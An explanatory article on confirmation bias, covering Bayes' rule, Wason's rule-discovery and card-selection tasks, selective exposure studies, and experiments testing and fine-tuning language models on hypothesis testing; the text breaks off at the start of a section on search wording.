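# Confirmation bias and the dismissal of contrary evidence in people and AI agents

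## What confirmation bias is and what unbiased reasoning would look like

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, trust or remember evidence for one's existing beliefs more than evidence against them. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s, and researchers now run similar experiments on AI systems. The word "bias" implies a standard that the reasoner falls short of. For beliefs held with varying confidence, the usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem about how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

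### The effect and its possible causes

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed the experiments up to that date and used the term for handling evidence in ways that are "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in ...". Nickerson applied it only to people who do not realise they are being one-sided, which excludes deliberate advocacy. A defence lawyer, for example, may present only the favourable evidence but privately judge the case fairly.

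Disconfirming evidence, or evidence against a belief, is evidence that is more probable if the belief is false than if it is true, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Motivated reasoning, by contrast, is reasoning steered by a wish for a certain conclusion, usually without the reasoner noticing. Confirmation bias is a lopsided treatment of evidence, and motivated reasoning is one possible cause of it.

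Each can occur without the other. A patient who believes that a lump is cancer, and badly wants to be wrong, may look for reasons to think it harmless, so the wish works against the belief. Bias can also occur with no obvious wish behind it. Born (2024), in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, describes an experiment in which 157 veterinary students scored friendly and hostile contacts among pigs in two videos. The experimenters said that the pigs in one video came from a highly social breeding line. Both videos were the same footage, with one copy mirrored and slightly altered in brightness, yet the students reported more friendly contacts and fewer hostile ones among the supposedly social pigs. The students had nothing to gain from either result, although Born concedes that many students are eager to please a professor.

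Some definitions of confirmation bias don't clearly separate the effect from its possible causes. NIST's *bias, confirmation*, an entry in a US lexicon for forensic scientists, lists "desires" with preconceptions and expectations among the things that the bias supports. The term is more useful if it refers only to the effect, because an experimenter can measure uneven treatment of evidence before anyone knows what caused it.

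### Bacon, Wason and the origin of the phrase

Francis Bacon described confirmation bias in the *Novum Organum* of 1620. He wrote that people who have adopted an opinion interpret everything else as agreeing with it, and neglect or explain away contrary instances even when these are more numerous. Bacon retold a story about Diagoras, an ancient atheist. Someone showed Diagoras tablets that shipwreck survivors had hung in a temple after praying for rescue, and asked whether he still denied the gods' power. Diagoras asked where he could see the people who had prayed and drowned.

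Bacon also anticipates the distinction between effect and motive in this passage, which Donaldson (2013) newly translates in the James Lind Library's *Francis Bacon's comments on the power of negative observations*. Bacon held that affirmative instances move the mind more than negative ones even when "delight and vanity" play no part, although the negative instance has more force in deciding whether a general claim is true.

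Experiments came much later. In 1960 the British psychologist Peter Wason published a number puzzle in which most students announced a wrong rule after trying mainly examples that fitted it. Many accounts, including Born's, also credit Wason with coining the phrase "confirmation bias" for this result. The phrase does not appear in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, which contrasts "enumerative" thinking, or collecting instances that fit, with "eliminative" thinking, or trying to rule hypotheses out. Goranson (2020), in *"confirmation bias" and "written out of"*, checked the 1972 book on reasoning that Wason wrote with Philip Johnson-Laird and found the concept but not the phrase. In the same exchange, the word researcher Garson O'Toole found "bias toward confirmation" in a 1959 work on child development.

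The Oxford English Dictionary's first example of the phrase "confirmation bias" dates from 1977. Shapiro (2025), in *Antedating of "Confirmation Bias"*, found it in a 1976 doctoral thesis by James Levin, who applied it to a computer model of thinking. *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment* (Mynatt and Doherty, 1975) may be older still, but only one index record supports that date. In 1977 Mynatt, Doherty and Ryan Tweney wrote that the work of Wason and Johnson-Laird suggested "the existence of a confirmation bias". Sentences like this may have led people to credit Wason with the phrase, though on present evidence the experiment is his and other people put the phrase into print in the mid-1970s.

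### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose an engineer is looking for the cause of defects in a batch of metal parts, and gives a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that a worn cutting tool is to blame. This is the prior, the probability before a new piece of evidence. The probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them most simply through odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

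posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. The engineer's prior of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 halves the odds to 2 to 1, which gives a posterior of about 0.67. The engineer should still think the tool is probably to blame, but with less confidence.

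Both probabilities in the ratio matter. Scratches on the parts may fit the worn-tool hypothesis very well, but if scratches are just as common when something else is the cause, the ratio is 1 and finding them should not change confidence in the hypothesis. Nickerson cites a series of experiments in which people considered how well an observation fitted their hypothesis but ignored how well it fitted the alternatives. Psychologists call this habit pseudodiagnosticity, and it can make uninformative evidence look like support even to someone who does not care about the answer.

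Suppose an engineer starts with a probability of 0.8 and receives ten independent findings, five with a ratio of 2 and five with a ratio of 0.5. The ratios multiply to 1, so an unbiased engineer stays at 0.8. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and give each finding a weight. In base 2, the prior odds of 4 to 1 count as +2, each supporting finding as +1 and each contrary finding as −1. If a biased engineer gives contrary findings half their proper weight, the total is 2 + 5 − 2.5 = 4.5, which corresponds to odds of about 22.6 to 1. The biased engineer's probability therefore rises from 0.8 to about 0.96, even though the evidence is evenly balanced.

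A colleague who starts at 0.2 and has the opposite bias ends at 0.04 after the same ten findings. Two unbiased people with those starting points would have stayed at 0.8 and 0.2, so the evidence would not have driven them further apart. They would still disagree, because Bayes' rule governs how beliefs change but does not set the prior.

### Conservation of expected evidence

A second rule follows from the first and applies before any result is in. The posterior, averaged over the possible results of a test, must equal the prior. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Statisticians have it from elsewhere, for instance from a 1983 paper by Goldstein that Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites. The proof takes two lines. Either the evidence E turns up or it does not, so the probability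 of the hypothesis H splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The right-hand side of the second line is the average posterior.

Suppose the engineer still puts the probability that the tool is to blame at 0.8 and orders a test that comes out positive with probability 0.7 if the tool is to blame and 0.4 if it is not.

| Result | Probability if the tool is to blame | Probability if it is not | Overall probability | Posterior |
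|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.875 |
| Negative | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.667 |

The average posterior is 0.64 × 0.875 + 0.36 × 0.667 = 0.8, the same as the prior. If an engineer accepts a positive result but dismisses a negative one and stays at 0.8, the average posterior is about 0.85. The engineer can then expect to grow more confident just by ordering the test. That cannot be right, because if the test is sure to strengthen the belief on average, the belief should already be stronger.

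Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a confessor to women accused of witchcraft. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. Anyone who followed a single trial would hear only one of these arguments, and it might sound reasonable, but Spee had attended enough trials to hear both.

The rule allows good and bad news to differ in frequency and size. LessWrong's reference entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. People with well-founded beliefs should therefore expect to see them mildly confirmed most of the time, so a long run of small confirmations is not a sign of bias. A better check is how much they change their beliefs on the rare occasion when a result goes against them.

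### When doubting a surprising report is correct

Reasoning that follows Bayes' rule can also look very much like confirmation bias. Suppose a reasoner gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.95, and a source with an 80% chance of being reliable reports that it is false. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one is right half the time. This report has a probability of 0.1 if the hypothesis is true and 0.9 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1/9 and the reasoner's belief should fall to 0.68.

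The reasoner should also think less of the source. The chance that it is reliable drops from 0.8 to 0.29, because an unreliable source is much more likely than a reliable one to contradict something so probable. If the source had agreed, that chance would have risen to 0.88. An observer who saw only these two judgments of the source might well mistake them for prejudice.

It is a mistake, though, to count the prior belief twice. A reasoner does this by first marking the source down to 0.29 and then using that lower figure to decide how much the same report should count, which gives 0.91 instead of 0.68. The defence also depends on having good grounds for the prior. A person with poor grounds for starting at 0.95 does not improve them by distrusting everyone who disagrees.

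Discounting contrary evidence does not prove that someone is biased. To show bias, an experimenter has to know how much doubt the evidence deserved, which is easiest when the experimenter has set the source's accuracy and told the participants what it is. In other studies, it is hard to tell whether people discounted the evidence because of what they wished were true or because of what they already had reason to believe.

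### Where bias can enter

Bias can enter at five stages of reasoning:

- Choosing a test. The engineer may look for scratches on parts where scratches would turn up whatever the cause.
- Gathering information. The engineer may consult only colleagues who share the suspicion, or may simply happen to work among them. Correct use of Bayes' rule on each opinion will not help unless the engineer also allows for how those opinions came to hand.
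- Judging evidence. A finding may get less weight because it is contrary, as in the calculation that ended at 0.96.
- Learning from outcomes. Over many repeated decisions, a person may adjust more after results that bear out a choice than after results that speak against it.
- Keeping a conclusion. When someone refutes the original evidence, a belief should return to where it would have stood without that evidence, and it may fail to do so.

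Memory can interfere at any of them. Nickerson reports work by Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults recalled the evidence as fitting their theories better than it had. Sometimes they misremembered the evidence and sometimes the theory.

A reasoner can do badly at one stage and well at another. In a 1977 experiment by Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney, participants worked out the laws of a computer-simulated environment. They mostly failed to choose settings in which they could test alternatives to their own hypothesis, but when they got explicit contrary results, they used them to reject wrong hypotheses. Calling these participants biased in general would obscure the fact that their difficulty was in choosing tests.

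### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It produces an answer one short piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, including the question and the answer so far. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which often improves the answer. Researchers read these steps for clues to how the model reached its answer, but the steps are not a record of the underlying computation. A model can write a plausible justification for an answer that actually depended on something else, such as a hint in the question.

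A language-model agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as search or code and reading the results. An agent tracing a software fault, for example, may propose a cause, run a test, read the output and decide what to try next. Its first guess usually stays in the text it uses to produce every later step, so an early mistake can bias both which tests it chooses and how it interprets their results.

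People disagree about whether such systems want anything, but an experimenter can measure the effect without settling that question. The experimenter can give a model a prior of 0.8 and the ten balanced findings, then check how far its final estimate is from 0.8.

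## How people and language models choose tests of a hypothesis

### The 2-4-6 task

In Wason's 1960 experiment, 29 students tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Wason told them that 2-4-6 fitted the rule and asked them to write down triples of their own, with a reason for each. After each triple he told them whether it fitted. They announced the rule when they felt sure of it, and could carry on if they were wrong.

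The rule was "increasing numbers". Most students first thought of something narrower, such as "numbers increasing by 2", and tried triples like 6-8-10 and 20-22-24. Any triple that increases by 2 is also an increasing triple, so the answer was always yes. Of the 29 students, six got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never reached a conclusion. By the end, 21 had found the rule.

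Wason also looked at how the students tested their guesses. A compatible test is a triple that fits the current guess, like 6-8-10 for "increasing by 2", and an incompatible test is one that does not, like 2-4-7. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the others. Among the students who were wrong at first, it was 0.50 for those who got the rule at their second announcement and 0.19 for the rest.

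These ratios do not prove that incompatible tests caused the success. The first group had only six members, and Wason did not assign students a testing method. A student who had several possible rules in mind would probably try more triples that broke their favourite rule, and would also be more likely to have thought of the correct rule.

### When a compatible test can refute a guess

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) used the term "positive test strategy" for the habit of testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts a "yes". They argued that much of what psychologists had labelled confirmation bias was this habit, and showed that whether people should make fewer such tests depends on how their guess relates to the true rule.

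A student might guess that the rule is "increasing by 2". The table lists four rules that the experimenter might have in mind, and 2-4-6 fits all of them.

| True rule | Relation to the guess | Compatible test that refutes the guess | Incompatible test that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Broader | None | 2-4-7 (answer: yes) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Narrower | 1-3-5 (answer: no) | None |
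| Three even numbers | Overlapping | 1-3-5 (answer: no) | 4-6-2 (answer: yes) |
| Increasing by 2 | Identical | None | None |

If the true rule is broader than the student's guess, compatible tests can never reveal the mistake. Suppose the guess is "increasing by 2" and the true rule is "increasing numbers". The triple 6-8-10 gets a yes under both, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, the answer gives no reason to prefer either. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, such as "consecutive even numbers", the student needs a compatible test to find the error. Any triple that breaks "increasing by 2" also breaks the true rule and gets the expected no, but 1-3-5 fits the guess and still gets a no.

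Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer that believes television is the way to advertise its products. If any visual medium would in fact work, its commercials will keep succeeding and it will never learn that magazines would have done as well. But if only prime-time television works, it will find out as soon as it runs commercials at other hours.

People usually do not know which of these situations they are in, but they may know roughly how common the property is. Suppose that 100 of a factory's 1,000 parts are defective, and that an engineer's hypothesis also predicts that 100 parts are defective, of which 60 actually are. The hypothesis is then wrong about 40 sound parts and 40 defective ones. Checking a random part from the 100 predicted to be defective refutes the hypothesis 40% of the time, while checking one from the other 900 refutes it only 4.4% of the time.

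In general, if a property occurs in a share r of cases and the hypothesis picks out the same share, then

chance that a compatible test refutes ÷ chance that an incompatible test refutes = (1 − r) ÷ r

For r = 0.1 the result is 9. A positive test strategy is therefore the better way to find errors when fewer than half of cases have the property and the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as have it. Klayman and Ha argue that most real hypotheses concern properties like this, such as developing a rare disease.

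Wason's rule meets the first condition, since only about one random triple in six is increasing, but it badly fails the second. Among triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100, 161,700 are increasing, but only 96 fit the guess "increase by 2". Every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so testing one never refutes the guess. Testing a random triple that doesn't fit the guess refutes it about 16% of the time. Wason chose the example 2-4-6 to lead people to guess too narrow a rule.

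The choice of test also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. An employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check the applicants who seemed competent. A doctor screening for a dangerous infectious disease should worry more about missed cases, and should therefore re-examine people who tested negative.

A positive test strategy is therefore not a bias in itself. The students in Wason's experiment went wrong when they became confident after a run of answers that several other rules also predicted. They may also have had little encouragement to explore, because the instructions that Born quotes asked them to cite "the minimum sets of numbers". Klayman and Ha mention later experiments in which people tested more widely when they could run plenty of tests and were under no pressure to answer quickly.

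### The four-card selection task

Wason devised a second puzzle in the 1960s, in which people choose evidence from a fixed set. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Participants say which cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

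The correct cards to turn over are A and 7, because an odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 2 can't break the rule, which allows any letter behind an even number. In the classic figures cited by Suomala and Kauttonen (2023) in *Computational meaningfulness as the source of beneficial cognitive biases*, 46% of people chose A and 2, 33% chose only A, and 4% chose A and 7.

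The neglect of the 7 is a robust finding. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, reports that Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird analyzed 228 experiments. To explain the result, they propose that intuition leads people to the cards that match the rule, and that deliberation then leads some of them to the cards that could be counterexamples. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017), also found that people tend to overlook a card that could falsify the rule.

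The earlier version also checked whether people decide about each card separately. For every real experiment, the researchers simulated 10,000 others in which each card had the same chance of being selected as in the real one, but the four choices were independent. According to the abstract of *The Wason Selection Task*, the real choices were more predictable than the simulated ones, so people must choose cards in combination. This counts against the many theories that treat the four choices as independent.

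David Kellen and Karl Christoph Klauer disputed how Ragni and colleagues then chose a best theory. In their critique, included in the news post *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), they argue that the chosen model often fails to fit the data and that the data cannot determine its parameter values. Ragni and Johnson-Laird replied that their critics wanted a model of all 16 possible selections, including rare guesses that do little to explain how people test hypotheses. The dispute is about the mental process, and neither side denies that people often overlook the 7 card.

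Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater asked instead whether overlooking it is a mistake. Their later review, *Optimal data selection*, argues that people choose the evidence they expect to reduce their uncertainty most, rather than attempting falsification, the search for results that would show a hypothesis to be false. By that standard, the most common selections are rational. The argument depends on the properties in the rule being rare.

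Suppose 10% of a factory's parts come from a certain machine and 20% of all its parts have scratches. The hypothesis is "if a part comes from this machine, it has scratches", and the alternative is that the machine makes no difference. The last column of the table shows how much examining one part reduces uncertainty on average, for someone who starts out considering the two equally likely and so has one bit of uncertainty.

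| Part examined | Matching card | What the engineer looks for | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if the machine makes no difference | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the machine | A | Scratches | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
| Scratched | 2 | Made by the machine | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| Unscratched | 7 | Made by the machine | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| From elsewhere | K | Scratches | 11% | 20% | 0.01 bits |

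An unscratched part from the machine would refute the hypothesis. But most unscratched parts come from elsewhere whether or not the hypothesis is true, so checking them will usually reveal nothing useful. Scratched parts cannot refute the hypothesis, but the engineer learns more from them on average. The four rows are also in the cards' usual order of popularity.

The result changes if the properties are common. If a fifth of letters are vowels and half of all numbers are even, the same calculation gives about 0.11 bits for the 7 and 0.03 for the 2. Oaksford and Chater's defence therefore depends on people assuming that the properties are rare, as they usually are in everyday life, even though this is false for the cards. It also depends on people treating the cards as samples from a larger population. If the question is only whether the rule holds for the four cards on the table, turning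 the 2 is unnecessary and leaving the 7 unturned is an error. Experimenters have also studied the effect of wishes by giving people rules that they would like to be false.

### Two ways to help people find the rule

Ryan Tweney and colleagues found in 1980 that a small change to the 2-4-6 task made it much easier. They asked people to discover two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. DAX triples were those that fit Wason's rule, and MED triples were all the others. The experimenters answered each test with "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) reports that about 60% of people got the DAX rule at their first attempt in this version, compared with about 20% in the original.

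Klayman and Ha point out that participants with two goals made even fewer tests of triples they expected not to be DAX, so trying harder to refute their guess doesn't explain the result. They treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and made positive tests of each. A triple proposed as an example of MED can refute a participant's idea of DAX, even though the participant was not trying to refute anything.

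Maggie Gale and Linden Ball studied this effect in experiments published between 2006 and 2012. In one of them, they gave participants an example of MED as well as the usual example of DAX. According to the summary in Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task*, about 75% of people succeeded when the MED example was 6-4-2, but only about 34% did with 9-8-1 and 20% with 4-4-4. 6-4-2 differs from the DAX example, 2-4-6, only in direction, which is the one property the rule depends on. A second goal therefore seems to help most when the MED example draws attention to that property, and an unhelpful example can remove most of the benefit.

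Branchini and colleagues tried to teach the search for contrasts directly. In the 2023 experiment, 60 people learned to list the properties of an example, take one property at a time, and test a case with the opposite property. The training used shapes to avoid giving away anything about numbers. The trained group and 60 untrained people then did the standard 2-4-6 task, with three attempts at the rule. In the trained group, 78% found the rule, compared with 37% in the untrained group. Almost all of the difference came from the first attempt, when 27 trained people and only three untrained people succeeded. Training made people slower, but 95% of the trained group tried a descending triple at some point, compared with 60% of the untrained group.

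This left open whether the opposites mattered or whether listing the properties was enough. The 2025 experiment added a group that listed properties and then tested triples with those same properties. Only 38% of this group succeeded, compared with 37% of people with no training, while the group that used opposites again reached 78%. People in the opposites group also proposed fewer triples before each attempt than untrained people, so their advantage came from better tests, not more tests. But the two conditions used in both experiments had success rates identical to two decimal places. The experiments may share some participants, in which case the second is not an independent replication of the first.

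Both methods let people keep testing in the way that comes naturally to them. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a 1989 article by Hilary Farris and Russell Revlin, describes a similar strategy, in which a person supposes that an alternative is true and tests it. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers" can suppose that it is "odd numbers" and propose 3-5-7. The triple is a positive test of the alternative and an incompatible test of the original guess.

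### Language models on the rule-discovery task

Researchers have also given the 2-4-6 task to people working with an AI assistant and to language models alone. Jhaveri and colleagues ran the largest experiment on models alone. They tested eight models but count eleven, because they tested three both with and without extended reasoning, the long intermediate working that some models produce before they answer. All eight date from 2024 or 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

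The researchers replaced Wason's single rule with 16 rules in four groups. Each group had five starting triples that fit all four of its rules. The triple 79-43-31, for example, fits "all prime numbers", "no number larger than the one before", "all positive" and "contains a prime". Pairing each triple with each rule in its group gave 80 episodes per model.

In each of an episode's 45 rounds, the model stated a guess, proposed a triple, and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. It got no feedback on its guesses. A second model judged whether each guess matched the hidden rule, and a third turned the guess into a short program that checked whether the next triple fitted that guess. A researcher checked samples of these judgements and agreed with at least 98.5% of those sampled.

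An episode counted as a success if the model guessed the right rule at any point, even if it later abandoned that rule. By this generous standard, success rates without any special prompt ranged from 6% for the smallest model without extended reasoning to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests was between 0.14 and 0.72, so every model made more compatible tests than incompatible ones.

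Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, both among those with extended reasoning and among those without it. But when three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 ran in both modes, extended reasoning raised their success while the ratio fell.

| Qwen3 model (billions of parameters) | Success without extended reasoning | Success with it | Ratio without it | Ratio with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
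| 8 | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 14 | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Better reasoning may have helped these models choose more informative compatible tests, or learn more from the same answers. The ratio can't separate these explanations because it counts all compatible tests equally.

Klayman and Ha's objection therefore applies to the ratio. Suppose the hidden rule is "all prime numbers" and a model guesses "all positive". The triple 80-44-32 fits the guess but not the rule, so testing it gets the answer "no" and refutes the guess. Under the ratio, this test still counts as a sign of confirmation bias. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and answer that their hidden rules are generally broad. Many are, but "all prime numbers" fits only about one triple in 500 in the range they used, and "all cube numbers" fits fewer than one in 10,000. A low ratio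 shows that a model mostly uses a positive test strategy, which is a good way to find errors for some of these rules.

Some of the successes also did not come from testing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found the rule in nine of 80 episodes, each time with its opening guess, before it had run any test.

### The two human methods as prompts

Jhaveri and colleagues then adapted the two methods for people into prompts for models. In the two-rule prompt, they asked the model for a DAX rule and a MED rule, as in Tweney's experiment. In the opposites prompt, they told the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. They also explicitly told it to try triples that contradict its current idea, so a higher ratio under this prompt partly reflects the model following that instruction.

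The paper's headline result, a rise in average success from 42% to 56%, matches only the six models that used extended reasoning. For them, the two-rule prompt raised success by about 15 percentage points and the opposites prompt by about 12, and both raised the ratio. For the five models without extended reasoning, the opposites prompt raised success by 6 points but the two-rule prompt lowered it by 6, and neither had a statistically significant effect on the ratio. A model that answers in a dozen or so words may not write enough to use the advice.

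The benefit also varied with the kind of rule. For rules about positive and negative numbers, the two-rule prompt raised the success rate of all six models with extended reasoning, Gemini's from 40% to 93%. For rules about number properties such as primes and cubes, four of the six did worse with the prompt. Klayman and Ha's analysis roughly predicts this, since three of the five number-property rules are narrow, and compatible tests can refute guesses that are too broad. Each figure comes from only 15 or 25 episodes per model, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

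A model might also do well because its favourite guesses happen to match the hidden rules. To check this, the researchers gave the three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed four tests. Higher ratios were still associated with more success, but the correlation was modest (0.34, where 1 is perfect). The opposites prompt doubled the ratio of the two larger models, from about 0.9 to 1.9 and from 1.0 to 2.0, but their success rates rose by two points at most. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that this version was too easy to leave much room for improvement. Another possible reason is that many of the extra incompatible tests did not help to separate the candidates.

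### Fine-tuning and transfer to other tasks

A prompt works only when someone includes it, so the researchers tried to make its effect permanent. They collected 72,000 tests that a model had proposed under the opposites prompt, then trained a model to propose the same tests when given only the ordinary instructions. Further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples is called fine-tuning. The hidden rules used in training differed from those in the final evaluation.

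Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to 64% after training on its own tests, slightly more than it had gained from the prompt. The same method raised Qwen3-8B from 21% to 35%, though that gain narrowly missed statistical significance. Qwen3-8B reached 59% when it was trained on tests that Qwen3-32B produced under the opposites prompt. Part of this gain came from having a better teacher, because training on Qwen3-32B's ordinary tests was enough to raise Qwen3-8B to 44%.

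The next experiment tested whether the habit would carry over to the Blicket task, which developmental psychologists invented to study how children work out causes. A machine turns on when certain objects, called "blickets", are placed on it. The rule may require at least one blicket, all of them, or exactly one. The model chooses which objects to place on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to name the blickets and the rule.

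Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned only on number triples, improved from 57% to 77% on this task. The versions of Qwen3-8B gained between 2 and 6 points, too little to rule out chance. The 32B model without this fine-tuning scored 86% when given an opposites prompt written for the Blicket task. Fine-tuning had evidently taught the larger model something that was not specific to numbers, but it helped less than a direct instruction.

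The last test used difficult mathematics problems from two collections, AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME. When a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers told it so and asked it to try again, up to five times. The share of problems that Qwen3-8B had solved after these retries rose with fine-tuning from 33% to 60% on AIME and from 30% to 40% on BeyondAIME. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 73% to 80% on AIME and from 52% to 54% on BeyondAIME, differences that could easily be due to chance.

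Jhaveri and colleagues compare a model that repeats a failed solution to a person who looks only for support for a wrong hypothesis. The comparison is loose because the model did not have to look for contrary evidence in the mathematics test; the researchers supplied it. The experiment also did not include a version of Qwen3-8B trained on its own tests under the ordinary prompt, so the improvement in mathematics could come from learning to try alternatives or from the extra training on long chains of reasoning.

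## How the information that reaches a reasoner becomes one-sided

In Wason's rule-discovery task, the experimenter answers truthfully about every triple, so participants can go wrong only in what they ask and what they conclude. In everyday life, most evidence comes through other people, search engines and chatbots, and it may favour one side before the reasoner weighs it. This happens mainly when people choose sources that agree with them, word questions in ways that bring back answers supporting their view, or rely on a source that adapts to what they already believe.

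### How selection misleads a careful reasoner

The engineer in the earlier example again starts with a probability of 0.8 for the worn-tool hypothesis, and ten evenly balanced findings are still to come. This time a colleague runs the tests and mentions only the five positive results, each of which doubles the odds. If the engineer assumes that these were the only tests, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 128 to 1, and the probability rises from 0.8 to 0.992. The engineer has applied Bayes' rule to each result and given it no more weight than it would deserve if the test had been picked at random.

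The mistake is in the likelihood ratio, which should compare the chance of hearing about these five results if the tool is to blame with the chance of hearing about them if it is not. An engineer who knows that the colleague ran ten tests and reports only positive ones can infer that the other five were negative, so the ratio is 1 and the engineer's probability stays at 0.8. The ratio is also 1 if the colleague would have kept testing until there were five positive results to report, because the engineer would then have heard the same news whatever the cause. To use evidence correctly, a reasoner needs to know something about how it was selected.

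### Choosing agreeable sources

Selective exposure means choosing to read or hear information that agrees with one's view. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined results from 300 experimental conditions. Participants typically stated an opinion or made a decision, then chose what to read from a list of titles or summaries, half of which supported their position. In an early example, mothers said whether genes or environment mattered more in child development, then overwhelmingly chose to hear the speech that favoured their answer.

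On average, people preferred information that agreed with their views by 0.36 standard deviations, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.92. If someone chooses between one article that agrees with them and one that disagrees, odds of 1.92 to 1 mean they pick the one that agrees about 66% of the time. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

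A two-to-one preference for one side can have a large effect over time. A reader with this preference who starts with a probability near 0.5 and reads 30 articles will see about 20 on one side and 10 on the other, even if the supply is balanced. If each article is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of its side, a reader who ignores the selection ends up with odds of about 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86.

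The preference also varied widely around the average. In some conditions people strongly preferred opposing information, and in others the preference for agreeable information was many times the average. The table shows the preference, in standard deviations, under the main circumstances that affected it. The figures for commitment come only from studies that varied commitment.

| Circumstance | Preference | Contrasting circumstance | Preference |
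|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tied to personal values | 0.51 | Issue not tied to them | 0.24 |
| Strong commitment to the view | 0.43 | Weak commitment | 0.15 |
| Closed-minded participants | 0.69 | Open-minded participants | 0.11 |
| Low confidence in the view | 0.45 | High confidence | 0.23 |
| High-quality agreeable articles | 0.41 | Low-quality agreeable articles | 0.00 |
| Agreeable information more useful for the task | 0.54 | Opposing information more useful | −0.39 |

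Most of this fits the idea that people protect their views. They are more selective when they are more invested in a view and when they are less sure of it. The figures for closed-mindedness are less reliable than the others because each comes from only six conditions.

The last row shows that the preference can reverse. People who expected to take part in a debate, for example, tended to choose the other side's arguments. Hart and colleagues count this as evidence that people also want to be accurate, but someone preparing a rebuttal may want to know the opposing case only to defeat it. A desire for accuracy should also make people less selective when a decision has real consequences for them. The meta-analysis found no detectable effect of personal consequences on selectivity after adjusting for other differences between the studies.

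Publication bias probably does not explain the average, since the standard checks showed no sign of it and the few dissertations reported larger effects than the journal articles. The heavy use of university students is a bigger limitation. Students were the participants in 84% of the conditions and showed a preference of 0.35, compared with 0.66 in the 13 conditions with older or mixed groups.

These experiments offered people a balanced list, but people often don't get one in everyday life. In a 1965 review, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears argued that people mostly hear views like their own because those views are the most common around them. A person can therefore end up with one-sided information without preferring it.

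When people prefer sources that agree with them, it may be because agreement is pleasant or because they think those sources are more reliable, which can be a reasonable inference from a well-founded prior. Jiwa, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, tried to isolate the first reason with a task in which people had no earlier opinion to defend. Participants played lotteries with a 50% chance of winning 20 cents but never saw the results. For each lottery, they chose one of two "psychics" to predict the result, after seeing five earlier predictions by each and whether they were correct.

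Participants strongly preferred the more accurate psychic. When both were equally accurate, they tended to choose the one who predicted more wins. Those who received more predictions of winning then believed they had won more often, and were more confident in that belief. In a second experiment, a different group rated how much they believed individual psychics, and did not find the optimistic ones more credible. This suggests that people had chosen the optimistic psychics partly because good news is pleasant.

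Not everyone did this. A model in which only accuracy mattered best fit 46% of participants. It was also reasonable to respond somewhat to the predictions, because every psychic had been right about at least three of the five examples. But participants had seen which psychics tended to predict wins, so they had the information to discount those predictions.

### Wording a search

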